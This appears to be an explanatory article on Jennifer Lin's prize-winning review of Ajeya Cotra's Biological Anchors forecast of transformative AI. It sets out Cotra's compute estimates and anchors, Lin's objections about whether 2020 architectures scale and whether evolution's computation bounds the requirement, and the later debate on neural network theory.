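# Jennifer Lin's Review of the Biological Anchors Forecast

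## The Biological Anchors forecast and Lin's review of it

*Biological Anchors external review* is Jennifer Lin's April 2022 critique of a widely used forecast of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, made the forecast in 2020 by comparing the computation needed to train such a system with quantities taken from biology. Lin's review won a prize in a contest for criticism, and the judges summarised its two main objections. The first is that current machine-learning architectures may not scale up to human-level general intelligence. The second is that nobody knows how to specify a set of candidate designs that both contains such a system and can be searched efficiently, which undermines the use of evolution's computation as an upper limit on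 the computation needed.

### From dates to computation

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a four-part draft usually shortened to Bio Anchors, Cotra (2020) replaced the question of when TAI will arrive with the narrower question of when some project could afford the computation to train a single transformative model. Computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. The forecast projects the FLOP that training would take, which falls as researchers find better algorithms, and the FLOP that the best-funded project could buy, which rises as hardware gets cheaper and budgets grow. The probability for a given year is the chance that, by then, the project could buy enough FLOP to train the model.

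Most of the work went into the requirement. For a neural network, Cotra estimated it with this formula:

Training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

- F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, the time in which it takes in as much data as a human does in one second. For a language model that is about three or four words of text.
- H is the effective horizon, in subjective seconds: how much experience a model needs before it can tell whether a change made it better or worse.
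- P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.
- K and α are constants from a scaling law, an empirical rule relating the size of a network to its appetite for data. The product K·P^α is the number of horizons' worth of experience that training takes.

Cotra based F on her central estimate for the human brain, 1e15 FLOP per second (a 1 followed by fifteen zeros). She raised this tenfold, to 1e16, because the architectures of 2020 seemed less efficient than the brain's. She then derived the parameter count from F. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and a model working at human speed would do that between once every ten seconds and ten times a second. This gives a range of 1e13 to 1e17 parameters. Cotra centred her distribution on 3e14, slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain.

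Cotra chose 0.8 for α. Rohin Shah, who edited the Alignment Newsletter, explained the choice in a summary beneath *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post in which Cotra shared the draft. He wrote that theory suggests data needs grow in proportion to parameters (α = 1), while the most relevant experiments on language models gave 0.37 or 0.74, depending on the measure.

With a horizon of one second, α = 0.8 and K = 1,700 (a value Cotra used in one of her examples), a model with 3e14 parameters needs 1,700 × (3e14)^0.8, or about 6.5e14 horizons. At 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, training takes 1e16 × 1 × 6.5e14, or about 6.5e30 FLOP, which is roughly 1e31. At the same rate, 1e31 FLOP is enough for 1e15 one-second horizons, or about 30 million years of experience.

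Cotra's median for the brain-sized network that needs the least training compute is also 1e31. But that network's horizon ranges from 1 to 1,000 seconds, with a median of 32, and at 32 seconds the same compute covers only about 3e13 horizons. Cotra combined whole probability distributions, so multiplying central values matches her medians only to within an order of magnitude or a little more.

Training compute grows in proportion to the horizon length, H. With H at one subjective year, about 3e7 seconds, the same calculation gives 2e38 FLOP, close to Cotra's long-horizon median of 1e38. The estimate therefore varies by seven orders of magnitude depending on the horizon length, which nobody can measure for a task nobody has yet trained a model to do. Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

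Cotra's case for long horizons starts with the premise that a transformative model must learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. Humans got that ability from natural selection, which gets feedback roughly once a generation. But shorter horizons may be enough, because human raters can immediately reward behaviour that will help later, and a model can chain short steps of reasoning into long ones. OpenAI's system for the video game DOTA beat strong players with a horizon of about two minutes, in games that last about twenty. Cotra also tried a toy model in which each longer timescale needs a fixed fraction less data than the one before. Depending on the fraction, the overall horizon was 15 minutes or 4.4 years.

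### The six anchors

An anchor is a biological quantity used to estimate how much computation training would take. Cotra used six anchors and weighted each by her probability that it describes the route to TAI that requires the least computation with 2020 algorithms, meaning the architectures and training methods available when she wrote.

| Anchor | What it takes from biology | Median training FLOP | Weight |
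|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation of one brain from birth to age 32 | ~1e28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Computing power of the brain; horizons of seconds to minutes | ~1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | Computing power of the brain; as many parameters as the genome has bytes | ~3e33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Computing power of the brain; horizons of hours to days | ~3e34 | 30% |
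| Neural network, long horizon | Computing power of the brain; horizons of months to years | ~1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation of all nervous systems over evolutionary history | ~1e41 | 10% |
| None of these is enough | – | – | 10% |

The three neural network anchors together carry 65% of the weight. The lifetime anchor starts from a much smaller number, the 1e24 FLOP that a brain running at 1e15 FLOP per second performs in a billion seconds. Cotra raised this estimate by about three orders of magnitude, partly because existing models already needed far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime, and partly because babies may be born with knowledge from evolution.

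She also took into account that no company had built TAI yet. DeepMind used 1e23 FLOP to train its StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, at a cost of about a million dollars. If that were enough for TAI, some company would presumably have built it already. So she ruled out requirements below 1e23 FLOP and gave less probability to those between 1e23 and 1e27, which removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon network's.

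The genome anchor assumes a model with the brain's computing power but only 7.5e8 parameters, and horizons of one to 32 years. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a compact model. She kept the anchor mainly as a hint about how much of a network's training might need long horizons.

### Prices, budgets and the date

Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 4e17 FLOP in 2025 and that this figure would double every two and a half years, levelling off at roughly two million times its starting value by 2100. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023), she assumed a billion-dollar training run in 2025 and a hundred-billion-dollar run by 2040, with spending eventually capped at 1% of the largest economy's output, by analogy with the Manhattan and Apollo projects. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required every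 two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, until the gains ran out.

That last assumption had the least support. It relied mainly on a study of image classifiers by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a longer halving time, reasoning that researchers can tune their methods to a benchmark but not to a transformative task that no model yet performs. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component.

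In a rough calculation for 2040, a dollar buys 64 times as much computation as it did in 2025, so a $100 billion training run performs about 2.6e30 FLOP. If the requirement halves every three years from 2025, the short-horizon network needs about 3e29 FLOP by 2040, well within what that run can perform, but the medium-horizon network still needs about 1e33, which is too much.

According to a guide to the report by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, the model combined the weighted anchors to give a 10% chance that training would be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The total could not exceed 90%, because Cotra assumed that TAI would not arrive this century if even the evolution anchor was too low. These dates are for when a training run becomes affordable. Cotra judged that the reasons for TAI to come later (missing data, regulation, unforeseen engineering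 trouble) roughly balanced the reasons for it to come sooner, and rounded her median for TAI itself to 2050. She thought medians anywhere from 2040 to 2080 were defensible.

The date is sensitive to the inputs on prices, budgets and algorithms. When Hadshar replaced Cotra's values with those of a panel of experienced forecasters, the median moved to about 2090. Events since the forecast have instead pushed the date earlier. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that algorithms have improved about threefold a year, while Cotra had assumed about 30%, and treats a date in the 2050s as no longer plausible. Cotra had already moved her median to 2040 in August 2022. Lin's objections concern the table of anchors, which neither correction changes.

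### What the result depends on

Every median in that table assumes that 2020 algorithms would be good enough, given sufficient computation. Cotra put the probability that the long-horizon network or something needing less computation would work at about 80%, and added another 10% for the evolution anchor. She gave a 10% chance that nothing on the list would suffice. She thought 25% was defensible too, but could not see how anyone would defend 50%.

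Cotra gave two likely reasons the long-horizon estimate might prove too low. Training might get stuck and fail to find a transformative model even though the space of networks contains one, or she might have underestimated the brain's power or the amount of experience learning takes. Lin raised a more basic question, whether the space of current algorithms contains TAI at all. She used the feedforward network, the simplest deep neural network, to show how one might argue that an architecture has limits that size does not remove.

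Cotra had a partial answer to evidence that something is missing. In 2020 no model could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She supposed that this takes a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with about 3e9 parameters, running at 1e11 FLOP per subjective second and trained with a horizon of one hour. The formula then gives 2e25 FLOP of training compute, which would have cost about $200 million at the time, so it was unsurprising that nobody had done it. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the gap as proof of a fundamental limit, but it is weak evidence that no limit exists, because a model would have failed in 2020 whether it was too small or the wrong kind.

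The evolution anchor gives a total amount of computation, 1e41 FLOP, but doesn't specify what to compute. Cotra read the anchor broadly, so that any successful training run of about that size would count, whether or not it imitated natural selection. Even on this reading, the anchor also assumes that some search would succeed with that much computation, and Lin objects that nobody can yet say which designs to search over.

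The forecast also treats computation as the bottleneck. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's chief executive, noted this in *Forecasting transformative AI*, his summary for lay readers, and wrote that a project also needs researchers, experiments and, perhaps hardest, a way to let the model attempt the relevant task an enormous number of times. He also answered the objection that modern methods cannot reproduce human reasoning, replying that the need for a breakthrough makes the forecast too early only if scientists cannot achieve it in the coming decades.

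### Publication and prize

Cotra finished most of the report by July 2020 and posted it for comment on the forum LessWrong on 18 September, under the title *Draft report on AI timelines*. Lin's review came about nineteen months later. It was entered as a Google document in the Criticism and Red Teaming Contest, a competition for critical work on effective altruism, the movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. Open Philanthropy is part of that movement, and many effective altruists working on AI risk had adopted Cotra's forecast.

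Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022), who organised the contest, accepted work from 25 March 2022 onwards and set a deadline of 1 September. They asked judges to reward entries by how much each one changed the judges' minds about something important. At least two people would read each submission, and no judge had a veto. The panel included Open Philanthropy's chief of staff, and the rules provided for judges to recuse themselves if they had a conflict of interest. The FTX Future Fund provided the money.

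The organisers had set aside $100,000 but awarded $120,000 to 31 of 341 submissions. Lin received $20,000, the standard top prize. Only one author, who had entered two linked pieces on charity evaluation, received more. Seven runners-up received $5,000 each, and twenty honourable mentions received $1,000 each.

The contest had ended by October 2022. Lin waited to post the review on the forums until she had finished a companion piece on the theory behind the review's technical section, *More Recent Progress in the Theory of Neural Networks*, dated 6 October 2022. She then shared the review, with a link to the companion piece, on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a linked site for technical work on AI safety. The Effective Altruism Forum has a separate linkpost.

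## Whether the algorithms of 2020 could scale to transformative AI

The neural network anchors rest on the assumption that 2020 algorithms would yield TAI given enough computation. Cotra pictured the result as a scaled-up version of the largest networks of the day, such as transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. Lin's first objection is that this assumption needs an argument, and that a famous theorem about neural networks does not provide one. The contest judges summarized the objection in one sentence, and Lin reproduced their summary in *A review of the bio anchors report*, the post that shared her review. She explains her reasoning in her replies to commenters and her companion post.

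### Representing a function and learning it

The universal approximation theorem shows that a large enough feedforward network, in which signals pass once from input to output, can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as desired. One could argue from this that a large enough network can do whatever a transformative model does, since that model computes some function of its inputs. A reader of the review doubted that Bio Anchors used the theorem. Lin pointed to page 19 of Part 4, where the theorem is the first point in a list, and added that her main concern was a later point, 2b.

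The theorem establishes that suitable weights exist, but training still has to find them using a limited number of examples. Hutter's lecture slides, *Universality of Neural Networks*, describe the ability to approximate a function as a necessary precondition for learning it. An architecture that lacks this ability is therefore ruled out, but having it is only weak evidence that an architecture could become intelligent. Even a lookup table, which nobody expects to become intelligent, can represent any function if it has one entry for every possible input.

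Lin's review illustrates the gap with addition. Charles, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, retold the example roughly like this: a feedforward network trained only on sums below 100, such as 12 + 17, will get 99 + 1 wrong, even though it is large enough to represent the rules of addition.

To see why, suppose the network has separate outputs for the units, tens and hundreds digits, and the correct hundreds digit is 0 in every training example. Weights that always produce 0 for that digit and weights that carry correctly both fit the examples perfectly. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, adjusts each weight in whatever direction reduces the error, so here it has only pushed the hundreds output towards 0.

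The failure depends on how the numbers are encoded. If each number is a single input instead of a string of digits, one neuron computing w₁a + w₂b can learn w₁ = w₂ = 1 from small sums and then add numbers of any size. The example therefore does not show a fixed limit of feedforward networks, but it does illustrate Lin's point that the theorem does not cover how a trained network will treat inputs unlike its training data.

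### A trained network as a regression

To get beyond single examples, Lin needed a general account of which functions training reaches. She took it from *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021), a monograph that applies methods from theoretical physics to neural networks. Most of the book concerns feedforward networks. Roberts and Yaida write that they chose these for teaching purposes, not because of any technical obstruction.

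Write f(x; θ) for the network's output on input x when its parameters are θ, and θ₀ for the random parameters it starts with. If training moves the parameters only slightly, by Δθ = θ − θ₀, then

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + Σ_μ φ_μ(x) Δθ_μ

Here φ_μ(x) is the derivative of the output with respect to parameter μ at the start of training. The formula is a linear regression. The φ's are its features, fixed before the network has seen any data, and the parameter changes are its coefficients. If training minimises squared error and runs to completion, the prediction for a new input x is

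f*(x) = f₀(x) + Σ_ij K(x, x_i) (K⁻¹)_ij (y_j − f₀(x_j))

The x's with subscripts are the training inputs, the y's are the correct outputs, and f₀ is the untrained network. The neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′) = Σ_μ φ_μ(x) φ_μ(x′), measures how similar two inputs are for the untrained network, and K⁻¹ is the inverse of the matrix of its values on the training set. The formula corrects the untrained network's output using its errors on the training examples, and the similarities to those examples set the size of each correction.

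Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, explain that suitable limits bring any architecture into this regime. The best-known limit is infinite width. In a layer of N neurons, each outgoing weight usually has a size of about 1/√N. If training shifts every neuron's activation by 1/√N in a helpful direction, the output changes by N × 1/√N × 1/√N = 1. With 10,000 neurons, each activation shifts by a hundredth while the output moves by a full unit. As N grows, the shifts shrink towards zero, and the network fits its data while its hidden layers stay as they were at random initialisation. Researchers disagree about how to define feature learning, but Simon and colleagues note that every definition requires the hidden activations to change, so an infinitely wide network of this kind learns no features.

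Real networks have finite width, and Roberts and Yaida treat this as a correction to the infinite case. The size of the correction depends on L/N, the network's depth divided by its width. *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (2021), an essay by Roberts, describes the infinite-width network as a toy model in which the interactions between neurons have turned off, and the expansion in L/N as a systematic way to bring them back. The next term in the expansion of f is

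½ Σ_μν ψ_μν(x) Δθ_μ Δθ_ν

where the ψ's are second derivatives of the output. With this term included, the output's sensitivity to parameter μ is no longer φ_μ(x). It becomes

φ_μ(x) + Σ_ν ψ_μν(x) Δθ_ν

This is an effective feature, and it depends on the training data because it contains Δθ. The trained network is still approximately a regression, but training has adjusted the features, and hence the kernel K, by an amount of order L/N. (The full formula at this order also needs third derivatives.) Lin's companion post presents this result as the book's main appeal. It makes precise the intuition that a network performs something like regression, but with suitable features that it learns rather than features designed by hand.

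### Memory, and the architectures left out

On this account, realistic networks learn only a small part of the functions they can represent. Lin wrote in the companion post that the book's results can rule out the hypothesis that feedforward networks scale to general intelligence, which she called "strawmannish". When Charles asked what exactly such a network could not do, she answered that regression is a very limited form of computation at the time of use, which rules out using memory, among other things.

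In long addition, for example, a person works column by column and remembers the carry, so the same few rules work for numbers of any length. A feedforward network makes one pass through a fixed number of layers and can't store a carry while it repeats a step, so it needs a separate part of the network for each column.

This argument is sound, but it owes little to Roberts and Yaida, since a feedforward network lacks memory however it is trained. Their theory is supposed to narrow down which single-pass functions training finds. The review describes those functions as "(approximately) the space of linear models with all possible features", and Charles objected that this hardly constrains anything. He is right about the phrase as written, because if one of the features is the correct answer, the linear model only has to copy it. A real restriction requires knowing which features training produces.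 The book's formula specifies them in principle, but it takes a further step to derive a list of tasks that a large network must fail.

Charles's larger complaint was that the technical section left out other architectures. Recurrent networks do have memory, because they pass an internal state from one step to the next, and he thought a feedforward network of any size might be unable to handle text the way they do. He asked why a result about feedforward networks should apply to recurrent networks or transformers.

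Lin agreed that she had given no crisp argument that other architectures fail to scale, and said she had not claimed to. She wanted to stop people from counting the approximation theorem as positive evidence. She also wanted to give an example of a strategy in which researchers derive a theory of what an architecture learns, as Roberts and Yaida did, and then check which capabilities fall outside it. In the comments on *A review of the bio anchors report*, she described her arguments as preliminary and said there were probably better ones about whether current algorithms include TAI.

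The remaining objection is much smaller than the judges' summary suggests. Cotra's leading example was the transformer, and Lin had no argument against transformers. Removing the theorem should lower confidence in 2020 algorithms only by as much as the theorem had raised it, so it should not affect anyone who relied on the record of language models instead.

### The dispute over parametrization

Roberts and Yaida thanked Lin for the companion post and endorsed her summary of their results. Another commenter thought the results applied only to networks with a bad parametrization, the rule for how initial weights and learning rates change as a network gets wider. The book uses the parametrization that leads to the neural tangent kernel. Under another, maximal update parametrization, the last layer's weights shrink in proportion to 1/N instead of 1/√N. The earlier sum becomes N × 1/N × 1 = 1,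 so each activation has to move by a full unit to produce the same change in output, and even an infinitely wide network learns features. Settings tuned on a small network also carry over to a large one. The commenter concluded that the book's results were not evidence for or against any claim about scaling.

Roberts and Yaida replied that their parametrization was close to common practice, that networks of finite width learn features under either parametrization, and that under theirs even infinite networks do so if depth grows in proportion to width. They left the question of which works better to experiment. They added that the other parametrization makes interactions in the network too strong for the book's methods, so nobody could write down the trained network in the same way.

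The commenter also objected that the expansion is most accurate near the infinite-width limit, where a network learns the least. Roberts and Yaida replied that many networks that work well in practice have a depth-to-width ratio of 0.01, or at most 0.1. The expansion's error is of the order of the ratio squared, so between one part in ten thousand and one in a hundred. A higher ratio brings more feature learning, but it also makes the gradients vary more from one random initialisation to the next, which makes training harder. Shortly afterwards, Yaida (2022), in *Meta-Principled Family of Hyperparameter Scaling Strategies*, derived a continuous family of rules with the two parametrizations at its ends, and worked out how depth must grow with width for large models to keep learning features.

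Since then the field has moved partly towards the commenter's view. Simon and colleagues report that it is widely accepted that infinitely wide networks can learn features, and conclude that the neural tangent kernel limit is probably the wrong one to study. They cite the work of Roberts and Yaida among studies of finite-size corrections. They also say that many theorists share an unproven belief that practical networks are noisy approximations to infinite ones, and that finite size mostly reduces performance in exchange for savings in data and computation. This belief is hard to reconcile with a theory in which wide networks learn features because their width is finite. On the other side, Li, in *Feature Learning in the Proportional Depth-Width Limit*, a 2026 talk on joint work with Hanin and Noci, confirms that networks can also learn features without maximal update parametrization if depth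 grows along with width. So far that analysis covers a single step of training.

Neither camp can yet apply its theory to transformers in the way Lin hoped. No single ratio like L/N describes a modern transformer, because its design also includes the number and size of its attention heads, its context length, and often many expert subnetworks. Simon and colleagues report that two ways of scaling a transformer's depth lead to qualitatively different solutions, and that it is unclear which matters more. The dispute undermines only Lin's second aim, the strategy for testing architectures. Her point about the approximation theorem holds under any parametrization.

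### What transformers turned out to do

Transformers have a version of the addition problem. When trained on short sums, they often fail on longer ones, which researchers study as a problem of length generalization. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025) came close to carrying out Lin's strategy. They characterised which functions an idealised transformer learner will extend from short inputs to long ones, and found that the theory predicted success and failure in experiments. Deciding which of two symbols occurs more often extends well to longer inputs, but deciding whether a symbol occurs an even number of times does not.

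Such failures have proved easier to get around than the addition example suggests. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Cai and colleagues (2025) kept a standard transformer and changed the training. The model solved problems slightly harder than those it had learned from, the researchers added its solutions to the training data, and they repeated the cycle. A model that began with 10-digit addition reached 100 digits. Each round went only a little beyond the data, as Lin's example would lead one to expect, but the new solutions extended the data for the next round. For addition, this result supports the doubt Charles raised in 2022, when he asked why a failure under one kind of training should rule out success under another.

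Memory proved to be even less of an obstacle. A language model produces text one piece at a time and reads everything it has written so far before producing the next piece. If it writes down its intermediate steps, the text serves as working memory, so it can record a carry in addition much as a person does on paper. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) proved that, under standard assumptions, a transformer that must answer at once cannot solve some simple sequential problems, such as simulating a finite-state machine. It can solve them if it may first write a number of steps proportional to the length of the input. A model that can use tools can also add numbers of any length by writing and running a short program. But the theorem is again about what a network can represent, so by Lin's own standard it cannot show that training will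 find the solution, which has to be checked in trained systems.

These systems have a strong record in mathematics. DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best secondary-school students, and wrote its proofs in the proof-checking language Lean. A year later, experimental language models from OpenAI and DeepMind each solved five of the six problems in ordinary prose and within the contest's time limit. The contest has new problems every year, so no training set contained these proofs, and finding them took many steps that each depended on earlier ones. These systems may have other limits, but it is no longer plausible that they can't go beyond their examples or hold on to intermediate results.

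Mathematics has an advantage over most work, though, because software can check a formal proof. Research into better ways to train AI lacks this advantage, since only slow and costly experiments can show whether an idea works. Such research is a likely route to TAI, so if models kept failing at it however much training they received, that would be strong evidence for Lin's side. Failure at one level of training would be weaker evidence, because Cotra's reply about video games would apply again.

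### Whether these are still 2020 algorithms

Successes since 2020 count in favour of the neural network anchors only if the successful systems still use the algorithms that the anchors assume. They mostly do, as far as their components are concerned. In July 2020 Cotra sketched how one might automate customer-service calls by training a language model on internet text, fine-tuning it on call transcripts, and then improving it by reinforcement learning from human ratings. For programming, she suggested rewarding a model when its code runs and passes tests. She also mentioned mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. According to Simon and colleagues, attention and mixture-of-experts layers are still the building blocks of the best transformers in 2026.

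The largest addition since 2020 is extensive training in written reasoning and tool use. Cotra distinguished steady improvements, which reduce the computation a task requires, from breakthroughs, which make an infeasible task feasible. Written reasoning is arguably a breakthrough, because it lets a transformer solve problems that it cannot solve in one pass. But the transformers of 2020 already read their own output as they wrote, so it was already available as memory. Researchers added training that taught models to use this memory, by methods that Cotra had partly described.

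On that reading, today's systems belong to the family of algorithms Lin was asking about, and their record is strong evidence that this family can do much more than a feedforward network could. The question is much harder to test on a stricter reading, in which "2020 algorithms" means that year's methods with only the amount of computation changed. Laboratories have little reason to spend a modern training budget on outdated methods, so the contribution of scale alone remains uncertain.

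## Whether evolution's computation sets an upper bound

Bio Anchors falls back on evolution in case 2020 algorithms cannot reach TAI at any size. Evolution produced human intelligence, so researchers could in principle imitate it without understanding brains, and TAI would then require no more computation than evolution used. Lin's second objection is that nobody knows how to set up this imitation, so evolution's computation cannot serve as an upper bound.

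Using the evolution anchor as a fallback halves the forecast's chance of failure. Cotra gave this anchor a 10% probability, the same as the chance that nothing on her list would be enough. So if the smaller anchors all fail, a training run with as much computation as evolution still succeeds half the time.

### The figure of 1e41 FLOP

Cotra multiplied the time since the first nervous systems by the computation that all nervous systems perform in a second. Animals split off from other organisms about 600 million years ago, or roughly 1e16 seconds. For the computation she used nematodes, tiny worms of which about 1e21 are alive at any moment, and assumed that each performs 1e4 FLOP per second:

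1e16 seconds × 1e21 animals × 1e4 FLOP per second = 1e41 FLOP

She chose worms because the average ancestor over that period was probably tiny. Larger brains would not have changed the total much, since seven billion humans at 1e15 FLOP per second perform about 7e24 FLOP per second, close to the worms' 1e25.

Cotra spent less time on this anchor than on any other. She expected researchers to improve on natural selection, since wild populations are far larger than an efficient search needs and survival is a noisy test of intelligence. She left the median at 1e41 anyway, partly to make up for computation she had omitted, such as simulating the DNA of early animals with very few neurons.

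Her main evidence that such a run would be enough was that AI had already come far with much less computation. AlphaStar's training took less computation than her model assigns to one second of evolution, yet the first animals with neurons were probably something like tiny jellyfish. The comparison shows that human designers can be vastly more efficient than evolution when they already have a suitable kind of network, but Lin's objection concerns the case where they don't.

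### A search needs something to search

Ahuja and Schmidt's 2023 review of the criticisms, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, lists three things that Lin thought a rerun of evolution would need: a complex environment, a search space of brain designs (the set of candidate designs that a search may try), and simulated bodies to connect the two.

In a passage that Ahuja and Schmidt reproduce, Lin writes that evolution seems to have searched a far wider range of designs than 2020 algorithms cover, and wider "in a way that we don't even know how to specify". Brains mix feedforward and feedback connections in complicated patterns. The rule that updates a brain's state from one moment to the next seems more complicated than a neural network's. A brain's architecture can also change during its life.

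Researchers who define the space of designs to search narrowly, such as variations on current networks, may leave out every design capable of general intelligence. If they widen it enough to be sure of including one, they may run out of computation before finding it. A commenter on *A review of the bio anchors report* thought it possible but unlikely that the search would fail even with 1e44 FLOP, a thousand times the anchor.

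In practice, researchers have kept the search space narrow. Google Research's *Using Evolutionary AutoML to Discover Neural Network Architectures* (2018) describes experiments that evolved networks from simple starting points and needed no expert input once they were running. But the building blocks, such as convolutions and batch-normalization layers, already contained a good deal of expert knowledge. After the first paper, the team reduced the search space further to make it more manageable. A narrow space works well when the right building blocks exist, but it is less promising for finding a missing ingredient, which may not be among them.

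To measure the problem, Lin suggested estimating the size of a space that covers the brain designs evolution explored, and then the computation needed to search it with various algorithms. A brute-force search, which tries every candidate, would give an upper limit. Ahuja and Schmidt recorded the problem's effect on the anchor as upward but unquantified, and wrote that they lacked the expertise to go further.

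A hypothetical calculation, with numbers from neither Lin nor Cotra, shows how few design choices a brute-force search can cover. Suppose that testing one design takes 1e30 FLOP. Then 1e41 FLOP allows 1e11 tests, enough to try every combination of about 36 yes-or-no choices (2^36 is about 7e10). A thousand times more computation would add only ten choices, whereas the human genome holds about 6 billion bits.

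### Why evolution did better than blind search

Natural selection keeps partial improvements and builds on them, so it does not try every combination. If each of the 36 choices helps or hurts independently, and a test can detect the difference, a search can settle them one at a time in about 36 tests. At that rate, 1e11 tests could settle more choices than the genome has bits.

According to *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, an essay on natural selection, a gene that raises the number of offspring by a fraction s takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread through a whole population of N. With a 1% advantage and a million individuals, that is 2,763 generations. This is slow, but selection can act on many genes over the same period without testing all their combinations.

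The limit of 36 choices therefore disappears if a path of small, detectable improvements leads to a good design. Whether such a path exists depends on how the search space encodes designs. DNA guides a brain's growth rather than listing its connections, and some small mutations produce small, workable changes to the brain. Researchers would need an encoding with a similar property.

Cotra had the same worry about the genome anchor. She wrote that even if researchers found a compact encoding whose space contained a transformative model, there would be very little evidence that current methods could search that space effectively. Her doubt applies equally to an artificial version of evolution.

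DNA in living cells is the only encoding that has certainly led to general intelligence, but the anchor counts only the computation done by neurons, not the chemistry in cells. Ahuja and Schmidt cite a blogger's estimate for simulating evolution molecule by molecule. It assumes 1e10 people with 1e28 atoms each and 1 FLOP per second per atom, then multiplies by a million for other life and the environment and by 1e16 seconds, which gives 1e60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt think 1 FLOP per second per atom is much too low, but a useful simulation could presumably leave out most of the atoms. Nobody knows how many could be left out before the evolutionary search stopped working.

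Even a faithful rerun of evolution might not produce intelligence. Intelligent observers exist only on planets where evolution produced them, so evolution's success on Earth may have been rare luck. Ahuja and Schmidt report an estimate by the forecaster Ege Erdil that correcting for this could raise the anchor by up to six orders of magnitude. Erdil also argued that no correction would be needed if the relevant abilities all evolved within the last ten million years.

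### Whether a practical search avoids the problem

Charles, who had also questioned Lin's technical section, replied that nobody would simulate evolution literally. He argued that natural environments rarely select for intelligence, so a practical search would force mutations, create suitable challenges and use abstract digital agents that run much faster. He also thought it implausible that the resulting AI would resemble a brain.

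This answers part of the objection. The search space doesn't have to contain a human brain, only something that can scale to general intelligence, and there may be many such designs. Well-chosen challenges would also reduce the computation each test needs and make it more informative. But someone still has to decide what the abstract agents can turn into, and Charles did not explain how. His changes also weaken the reason for trusting the figure, because evolution's success is evidence about the space it searched and the conditions at the time, and a faster search of a different space may not succeed.

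Charles added that demanding something close to the final design is like demanding to see an epidemic before preparing for one. By the time anyone could write the design down, someone would be running it. This is a good reason not to treat the missing search space as a sign that TAI is far away, but it does not re-establish evolution's computation as an upper bound.

Cotra's broad reading of the anchor also covers a run that trains an enormous neural network by ordinary methods. Such a run needs no new search space, because researchers have already designed the network and training only adjusts its weights. But it is then a larger version of the neural network anchors, and it fails as they do if the architecture lacks something essential. The evolution anchor avoids Lin's first objection only if the search can reach designs outside 2020 algorithms, which requires the search space that nobody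 can specify.

### The cost of the environment

Other critics accept that the search could work but dispute how much computation it would need. Cotra's figure counts only neurons, but a simulated animal also needs a world to sense and act in. Lin thought that simulating this world could take up a significant fraction of the total computation, though she did not expect it to be a technological bottleneck, given the state of virtual reality. Nuño Sempere focused on this omission in a separate critique in August 2022.

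Simple worlds take little compute to simulate. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that running the hardware for the video game Minecraft for a billion years takes 5e27 FLOP, and running an atmospheric simulation for as long takes about 4e29. Both are negligible compared with 1e41, but a single copy of Minecraft could not hold 1e21 worms.

A commenter replying to Sempere started from the 1e25 FLOP per second that the anchor allows for neurons. Adding 4e24 for the environment would barely change the total, and would give each ten-metre square of the Earth's surface nearly 1e12 FLOP per second, roughly what a high-end graphics card provides. Dividing the same 4e24 among the worms would give each only 4,000 FLOP per second. Simulating the environment would therefore add little to the total if the simulation can be coarse, but might add much more if every small creature needs detailed surroundings.

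Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to find the least detailed world in which intelligence could evolve, and made little progress. They also realised that an answer would defeat the anchor's purpose, because it would replace the computation evolution actually used with a guess about how much would have been enough. Charles's shortcuts have the same drawback.

They turned instead to an approach by Erdil that treats the whole Earth as a computer with a fixed energy supply of about 4e24 joules a year. Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At a temperature of 3 kelvin, the Earth's supply would pay for about 1e47 erasures a year. Erdil cut this by about eleven orders of magnitude for four reasons:

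- The Earth's surface is about a hundred times warmer than 3 kelvin.
- Each FLOP probably took evolution 100 to 1,000 erasures.
- Physical systems work far above the minimum energy.
- Most of the Earth's energy played no part in evolution.

That leaves 1e36 FLOP a year, or 1e45 over a billion years.

Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical minimum with the efficiency of the human body or the human brain, and got upper bounds of 2e40 and 6e40 FLOP, slightly below Cotra's figure. These are not safe upper bounds. A brain uses about 20 watts, so at 1e15 FLOP per second the Earth's energy supply over a billion years would power about 2e47 FLOP. The published bounds must include further discounts of more than six orders of magnitude. Ahuja and Schmidt also warn that converting energy into FLOP may be fundamentally flawed, and that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself.

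These estimates all give different figures for the amount of computation evolution performed. None of them specifies the search space, so a more accurate estimate would not answer Lin's objection.

### Bounding and pinpointing

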